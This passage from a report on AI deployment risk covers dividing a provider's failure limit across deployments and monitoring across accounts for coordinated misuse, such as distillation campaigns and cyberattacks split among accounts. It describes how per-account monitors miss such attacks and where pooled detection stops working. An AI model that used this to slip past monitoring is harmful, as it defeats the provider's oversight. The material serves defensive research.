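or one in a million a year. If the provider grows to 100,000 deployments and keeps the same limit for each, every deployment still passes, but the total rises to 0.1, or one severe failure in ten years. To keep the original total, the provider has to lower the limit to one in 10 million.

Dividing the total equally is often a poor choice. If 100 of the deployments can make payments and the other 9,900 only answer questions, the provider might reserve half of the total for the 100 that can make payments. Each of those could then have a rate of one in 20,000 a year, and each of the rest about one in two million.

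Customers can also exploit an equal division by splitting their traffic among more deployments. The owner of a deployment with ten times the permitted rate could spread the same traffic over ten deployments, and all ten would pass. The provider can keep the total within its limit by recalculating the share for each deployment, but this customer would then have ten shares instead of one. The provider can remove this advantage by giving each customer one share to divide among its deployments as it likes.

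No provider could confirm a failure rate of one in a million per deployment per year by watching for failures, since that would take about 300 failure-free years with all 10,000 deployments running. Aircraft manufacturers face the same problem, so they calculate the probability of a rare failure from the rates of more frequent failures that would together cause it. An AI provider could try this with two safeguards. If each deployment faces one severe attempt a year, the model fails to refuse one in 1,000 of them, and a separate filter misses one in 1,000 of those, the failure rate is one in a million per deployment per year.

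The second figure has to be the filter's miss rate on attempts that get past the model, which may be unusually hard to recognise. If the filter misses 10% of those attempts, the overall rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Because failures can be linked in this way, the FAA's guidance calls for a separate analysis of whether failures that a manufacturer assumes to be independent could have a common cause, such as a design or maintenance error.

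### Dividing a total expected shortfall

Limiting the total ES instead of the average number of failures takes account of failures that strike many deployments at once. But the provider then can't divide the limit equally among deployments, because some contribute more to the worst years than others.

The standard solution charges each unit its average loss in the cases where the total is at its worst, even if those are not the unit's own worst cases. Write $L_i$ for the loss of unit $i$ and $L$ for the total. The unit's contribution is

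$$c_i=\mathrm{E}\big[L_i \mid L \text{ is in its worst cases}\big].$$

In each of those cases, the units' losses add up to the total loss. Their averages over the same cases must therefore add up to the average total, which is the ES:

$$c_1+\dots+c_n=\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L).$$

*Can a regulatory risk measure induce profit-maximizing risk capital allocations?* (Mohammed, Furman and Su, 2021) traces this rule for dividing an insurer's capital among its business units to Tasche and Denault. Tasche derived it from the rate at which total ES rises as one unit grows. If a unit's contribution is 2 and the unit grows by 1%, the total generally rises by about 0.02. A provider whose total ES is 50 and whose limit is 40 could cut every unit's contribution by a fifth, or make the cuts in the units where they would cost least.

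Mohammed and colleagues also discuss an alternative rule, which averages each unit's percentage of the loss instead of its amount. For example, a unit might cause 5 of a total loss of 10 in one worst case, and 10 of a total of 100 in another that is equally likely. The standard rule divides the unit's average loss of 7.5 by the average total of 55 and assigns it about 14% of the risk. The alternative averages 50% and 10% and assigns it 30%. The alternative can suit an insurer maximising its profit, but the standard rule is more appropriate for limiting harm because it gives more weight to the larger disaster.

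### How the level changes each unit's share

The contributions always add up to the total, but they can depend heavily on the level of the ES. In this example, 90 deployments run on model A and 10 on model B. Each model has a 0.5% chance a year of a failure that causes a loss of 1 for each deployment running on it, and the two never fail in the same year.

At 99%, the worst cases are the 0.5% of years in which A fails, with a loss of 90, and the 0.5% in which B fails, with a loss of 10. The total ES is 50. Every deployment fails in half of those years, so each one's share of the total is 0.5. At 99.5%, the worst cases include only A's failures. The total ES is 90, and the share is 1 for each of A's deployments and zero for each of B's.

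| Level | Total ES | Charge for each deployment on A | Charge for each deployment on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99.2% | 60 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 99.5% | 90 | 1 | 0 |

(At 99.2%, the worst 0.8% of years include only part of the years in which B fails. A simpler formula, which averages over all years with a loss above the VaR, would leave B out altogether and give a total of 90.)

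B's deployments are exactly as likely to fail as A's, even though their charge is zero. A provider that looked only at the 99.5% level could add 70 deployments to B without raising the total ES or adding any charge, although a failure of B would then cause a loss of 80 instead of 10. At 99%, the same expansion would raise the total ES from 50 to 85. However, every deployment has the same charge at 99%, so the charges give a provider no reason to move deployments off the crowded model.

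The provider should therefore calculate the charges at more than one level, and choose the levels before it knows which teams or customers will benefit. It can also average the charges across levels. With equal weight on 99% and 99.5%, each of A's deployments is charged 0.75 and each of B's 0.25. These charges add up to 70, the average of the totals at the two levels (50 and 90).

Estimating a charge for each deployment separately is often impractical. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent deployments, the 99.9% ES was 5.7 failures. A simulation of 100,000 years would have 100 years in the worst 0.1%, with about 570 failures among them, so more than nine in ten deployments would appear to contribute nothing. A better method is to estimate the contribution of a large group of similar deployments and divide it equally within the group.

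### What present AI thresholds count

AI developers' published thresholds mostly apply to one model at a time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, all tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, depends on whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, regardless of how many people use the model. None of these versions limits the total harm from all of a model's deployments.

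The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to define tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities. They may add estimates of risk, so a developer could set a tier for total risk, but the code doesn't require one. The code lists the number of users among the sources of risk to consider. The AI Act also treats the number of business users as a factor in whether a model counts as having systemic risk, but doesn't limit that number. California's SB 53 sets a threshold for a single incident and doesn't limit total risk either.

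The thresholds Anterola and colleagues propose come closer to a total limit because they are based on expected harm, which doubles if the yearly number of attempts doubles.

Developers have good reasons to use capability thresholds. They can test capabilities before release, but can only guess how many deployments there will be. For the gravest threats, one successful user may be enough to make a model unacceptable without strong safeguards. But a threshold only determines when safeguards are necessary, and how reliable they must be also depends on how much the model is used.

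### When to recompute the limit

The most obvious time to recompute the limit for each deployment is when the number of deployments exceeds the number used in the calculation. A provider with 10,000 deployments could divide the total limit among 20,000, which gives each deployment a limit of one in two million instead of one in a million. If the number of deployments grew by 10% a month, the provider would have about seven months before it had to recompute.

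Without such a reserve, if the first 10,000 deployments use up the entire total, the provider has to tighten their limits, refuse new deployments or openly accept a higher total. Several nuclear regulators have made their goals for new reactors ten times stricter than for existing ones. This slows the growth in risk but does not stop it. If a site has two old reactors, each with a rate of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years, adding two new ones at the stricter goal would raise the simple sum of the rates from 20 to 22 accidents per 100,000 years.

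Changes to existing units can also gradually use up the limit. Gordon and colleagues list two tests that Swiss rules use to address this for nuclear plants. A change must add less than one core-damage accident in 10 million years, and the plant's average must be below one in 100,000 years. With the first test alone, a hundred changes could each pass and together add nearly as much risk as the second test allows for the whole plant. An AI provider that updates a model every week needs both tests for the same reason. The FAA's guidance requires at least a review of how any modification affects the existing safety assessment, even if the review finds that nothing has changed.

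A provider should also recompute the limit in these cases:

- Two groups of deployments begin to share a model, filter or tool, which can raise the total ES.
- Deployments gain a new ability, such as making payments, that increases the harm a failure can do.
- A severe failure occurs, or testing reveals one that the calculation left out.
- The provider applies the limit to a new kind of product. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for one category of new vertical take-off aircraft use the same one in a billion for catastrophic failures. The figure may still be suitable, but the estimates behind it, including the hundred conditions, date from the design of Concorde.

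## Monitoring across accounts

A provider divides its total limit before it knows how people will use the model. Once the service is running, it also has to notice when several accounts are working on one harmful task. Someone who splits a task by size may leave too little evidence in any single account to justify a review. The provider can pool evidence by adding up weak signs of misuse across several accounts before making a decision.

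### Adding up weak signs

Suppose a monitor gives every account a suspicion score each week. Harmless accounts' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The provider reviews any account that scores above 3, which includes 0.135% of harmless accounts. A misuse campaign uses 100 accounts and raises the score of each by 0.3 on average, so the monitor flags 0.35% of them, or less than one account on average. If the provider has a million harmless accounts, about 1,350 of them will be flagged for review in the same week.

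If the provider knows that the 100 accounts are linked, it can add their scores together. The campaign raises the sum by 30 on average. If the scores vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{100}=10$, so the campaign shifts the sum by 3 standard deviations. For $m$ linked accounts that are each shifted by $\delta$, the combined shift is

$$\frac{m\,\delta}{\sqrt{m}}=\delta\sqrt{m}.$$

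With the threshold still at 3 standard deviations, the monitor catches the campaign half the time and flags only 0.13% of harmless groups.

| Accounts known to be linked | Combined shift | Chance of catching the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.35% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 200 | 4.2 | 89% |
| 400 | 6.0 | 99.9% |

The calculation depends heavily on the scores being independent. A class of 100 chemistry students may ask about the same reactions in the week before an exam, so their scores rise together. If the correlation between any two accounts is only 0.05, the standard deviation of the sum is 24 instead of 10. A provider that still flagged every group with a sum above 30 would flag 11% of harmless groups. If it raised the threshold to bring that rate back to 0.13%, it would catch only about 4% of campaigns.

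Pooling can still work well when the links are good. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes an incident on a commercial platform where one warning sign applied to nearly all of about 3,300 abusive users, but also to many honest ones. Alone, the sign would have produced more than 20,000 alerts in a day, only 16% of them correct. When the platform grouped users by their shared connections and flagged those in groups where the sign was unusually common, it still found nearly all the abusive users, and more than 91% of the alerts were correct. False alerts fell from roughly 17,000 to about 300. This was a single incident, and the abusive users had connections that the platform could see.

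### Searching for groups that nobody has linked

Without such connections, the provider has to find the group as well as judge it. If it picked the 100 accounts with the highest scores and added those up, it would keep accusing harmless accounts that happened to score high that week. Among 10,000 harmless accounts, the top 100 have an average score of about 2.7 by chance, so their sum is about 267, while the campaign's 100 accounts typically add up to 30.

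Testing every possible group is no better, because the number of ways to choose 100 accounts from 10,000 has 242 digits. The provider needs some other clue, such as similar requests or activity at the same times, to reduce the number of groups it tests. Even then, each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise. In the next table, the chance of any false alarm in the whole search is at most 0.13%.

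| Groups tested | Threshold (standard deviations) | Chance of catching the 100 accounts | Linked accounts needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 4.5% | about 245 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.95 | 0.16% | about 390 |

The table also assumes that the provider tests the campaign's accounts together as one group. If the provider's clue splits them evenly between two groups, each half has a shift of only 2.1. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, which tests its method partly on Amazon reviews, limits its claims to cases where the same identities take part repeatedly and the platform can link them.

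### What providers have recorded

The most detailed public records of coordinated accounts concern distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A typical request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, looked harmless by itself. The pattern became clear only when variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts using evidence such as IP addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

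Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributes the largest to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, that campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Another campaign sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. A per-account volume limit might well stop the Alibaba campaign, but a limit low enough to stop the smaller one would also stop a great many ordinary users.

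Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require users to prove their identity.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the harvesting of Claude's reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering, by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes this as a 10- to 100-fold reduction. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that this is Anthropic's own estimate for its own platform, and that the company does not know how long the effect will last. The lower total is good news, but it doesn't show how well Anthropic finds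 linked accounts, because the new methods also restrict how much reasoning any account can obtain.

None of these records include undetected cases. Suppose a provider measures a fall from 100 units of harvested data to 5, but missed another 20 units both before and after. The true fall is from 120 to 25, or 79% rather than the measured 95%. For the same reason, the rise from 16 million exchanges in the February report to 151 million for one company in September could reflect more misuse, better detection or both.

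Records can also omit some of what the provider found. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, but describes them as a subset of the company's bans. One provider's records also cover only its own service, while the NSA, CISA and FBI report in a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation that companies spread their activity over several providers and platforms.

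A provider with two separate detection methods can roughly estimate how many campaigns it has missed. If one method finds 60 campaigns, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the second method has found half of the first method's campaigns. If it also found half of all campaigns, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so both methods missed about 20. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find the same easy cases, which is likely when they use similar evidence.

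### A test with divided cyberattacks

Experimenters know how many attack campaigns they created, so they can measure the share a monitor misses. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested pooling evidence across accounts to detect attacks that a program had split among them. The program gave GPT-5.2 parts of a cybersecurity task, and no account received the whole task. A standard monitor, which reads one account's conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

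Their own monitor works in four steps:

1. A language model gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from other accounts.
3. It adds up the highest scores in the cluster. If the sum passes a threshold, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, the case goes to the next step.
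4. A language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

Only a small share of requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic is hardly slower than with the standard monitor.

Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless conversations, mostly from programming and web-browsing tasks. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught 85.0% of attacks, compared with 68.3% for the standard monitor. It also reduced the measured time to detection by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. They count a missed attack as if the monitor had detected it at the attack's last step, so part of this improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

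To catch 85.0% of attacks, the pooled monitor refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor would have had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. Pooling roughly halved false alarms, but 4.30% is still far too high for most services. A provider with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 43,000 of them. Stricter settings reduced the false-alarm rate to 1.47%. At that rate, the pooled monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%.

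Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of pooling narrowed as harmless traffic grew from 10 to 100 times the harmful traffic. This is expected, since more traffic means more clusters that look suspicious by chance. A real service may have a million harmless conversations for each harmful one, far beyond the range they tested. However, both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes.

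Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also caught many ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, because people tended to reuse variations of the same attempt across sessions. The exercise showed that ambiguous requests caused false alarms by staying in a cluster's memory too long and counting against later users. In response, the researchers began removing duplicates and using only the most suspicious entries.

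### A test with requests as the only evidence

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asked what a provider can learn if payments, internet addresses and other records don't connect the accounts. Khilar took real conversations from WildChat and treated each internet address as an account, then added a distillation campaign to each week's traffic. The campaign's 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 requests, and each account sent no more than a typical user.

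The monitors summarise the topics of each account's requests and compare them with the previous month's traffic. They then look for a group of accounts whose topics differ from normal in the same way, and score it against the most unusual groups from earlier weeks. Calibrating on randomly shuffled accounts instead would break up classes, companies and other harmless groups, so the monitor would flag them when they reappeared in real traffic. The threshold also has to be updated as traffic changes. Khilar set one on early weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it fired in 12% of later weeks without a campaign.

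Khilar settled the design using 24 weeks of data, then tested it once on 17 later weeks. Three versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns, whose requests came from a set of mathematics problems, in 86 to 100% of those later weeks. False alarms occurred in about 2% of weeks, twice the intended rate. Monitors that checked each account separately had caught almost none of the same campaigns in the earlier weeks. Because the design was tested only once, on unseen data, this is stronger evidence than most results in the field, although 17 weeks is a small sample.

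The result does not apply to a large service. The 50 linked accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the test, but they would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. When linked accounts were 2.5% of the total or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms near the intended rate.

The monitor failed in larger populations because it could no longer find the campaign's 50 accounts by itself. When Khilar gave it the correct list, the accounts still scored above the threshold. When it started with 30% of the accounts, it could find 96 to 100% of the full set, at least when Khilar told it the size of the campaign and chose the threshold with hindsight. Payment records that connect 15 accounts may therefore be enough to uncover the other 35, even if requests alone would have uncovered none.

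Campaigns also differ in how much they gain. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. The campaigns that no monitor caught improved the model's mathematics at most 42% as much as an easily detected one did. This is somewhat reassuring about distillation, but the figure comes from one small model and one set of problems. It also doesn't measure the risk of misuse that needs only a few answers.

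An auditor can ask a provider to repeat such a test on its own past traffic. The inserted accounts should be as small a share of the total as those in a real campaign, and the provider should report false alarms for the same weeks. A high detection rate when one account in five is linked is almost no evidence of how well detection works when one in 2,000 is.

### A limit that no monitor can exceed

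Some harmless groups may look identical to a campaign in the data available to the monitor. A company that tests a model from ten accounts before buying it might send the same math problems as a distiller would. Khilar proves a limit on detection in such cases.

Let $\pi$ be the share of campaign-free weeks in which an identical harmless group appears, and let $\alpha$ be the monitor's false-alarm rate, the share of campaign-free weeks in which it fires. Let $\beta$ be the chance that the monitor fires in a week with a campaign. Since the harmless group looks the same, the monitor must also fire with probability $\beta$ when that group appears. Those weeks alone produce false alarms at a rate of $\pi\beta$, which can't be more than the overall rate:

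$$\pi\beta\le\alpha\quad\Rightarrow\quad\beta\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

| Share of weeks with an identical harmless group | Most campaigns a monitor can catch with false alarms in 1% of weeks |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | no limit from this formula |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |

If such groups appear in 10% of weeks and the provider wants to catch 80% of campaigns, it has to accept false alarms in at least 8% of weeks, or about four a year. A better algorithm can't lower that figure, because the proof covers every test that uses the same information. The provider could lower it by collecting new information that differs between the two groups. For example, a verified business address might distinguish a customer testing a model from a group of fraudulent accounts.

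The limit assumes that the groups match exactly and that the rest of the week's traffic doesn't depend on which group is present. But close matches can also cause false alarms. In Khilar's earlier weeks, harmless groups that ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off the monitor in 79 to 80% of cases, about as often as distillation did. Groups that ran a test on a broad mixture of subjects set it off in only 2 to 7% of cases.

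When a campaign differs even slightly from harmless groups, a provider can catch it eventually by adding up evidence over time. Suppose a known group's combined score is shifted by $s$ standard deviations every week, and the weeks are independent. A classical result that Khilar applies gives the average wait, for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, as roughly

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{s^2/2}\ \text{weeks}.$$

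With $\alpha=1\%$ and a shift of 1, the shift that 11 of the accounts in the first example would produce, the wait is about nine weeks. With a shift of 0.5, it is about 37 weeks. During a nine-week wait, a campaign sending 30,000 requests a day, close to the rate in Anthropic's ten-day case, would send nearly two million. Waiting for stronger evidence is therefore more reasonable when each request does little harm than when one success could be a disaster.

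### Customers flagged by mistake

A false alarm about a group can affect every customer in it. Suppose a provider tests 10,000 groups of 100 accounts each week, and ten of the groups are real campaigns. If the monitor catches 80% of campaigns and flags 1% of harmless groups, it flags eight campaigns and about 100 harmless groups. Only 7% of the flagged groups are campaigns, and automatic bans would remove about 10,000 innocent customers. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the monitor would still catch eight campaigns but flag only about ten harmless groups, so 44% of the flagged groups would be campaigns. That is accurate enough to decide which cases people should review first, but not to ban accounts automatically.

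Even a low false-positive rate can block many harmless requests. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic gives a rate below 0.1% for the classifiers that block distillation. At a rate of 0.1%, a provider that receives 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. Anthropic can charge for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, so a customer may pay for the provider's mistake. Refunds after a successful appeal would give the provider a reason to keep the rate low.

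Khilar recommends that a person review the evidence before the provider acts. The monitor detects an unusual concentration of topics, and somebody has to find out why it arose. A reviewer should check the following:

1. Is there evidence of a connection that the monitor did not use? If similar requests triggered the alarm, reading those requests again adds little. A shared payment card or matching technical records would add more.
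2. Could the group have a harmless reason to act alike, such as a university course, a company's tests, a popular template or a reseller with many users?
3. Is the account's owner the person using it? Anthropic found that some campaigns used credentials stolen from legitimate companies. Such a customer needs a warning and a new key, not a ban.
4. What did each account do? An honest customer may be in the group only because of one similar request, so the reviewer should decide on each account as well as on the group.
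5. Who is missing? When one of Khilar's monitors fired in the earlier weeks, 94 to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but they were only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts.
6. How serious and how certain is the harm? An identity check or a temporary limit is easier to reverse than a ban, but a credible threat to life may justify immediate suspension while the review continues.

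The provider should record the outcome of every review and appeal to measure how often its alarms are wrong. These records don't include the campaigns that the monitor misses. To estimate how many there are, the provider can mix randomly chosen unflagged groups into the reviewers' work without telling them which are which. If reviewers found no campaigns in 300 of these groups, up to 1% of all unflagged groups could still be campaigns. Among 10,000 groups, that would be about 100, ten times as many as in the example. A random sample this small can't confirm that serious campaigns are rare, so the provider also has to insert test campaigns.
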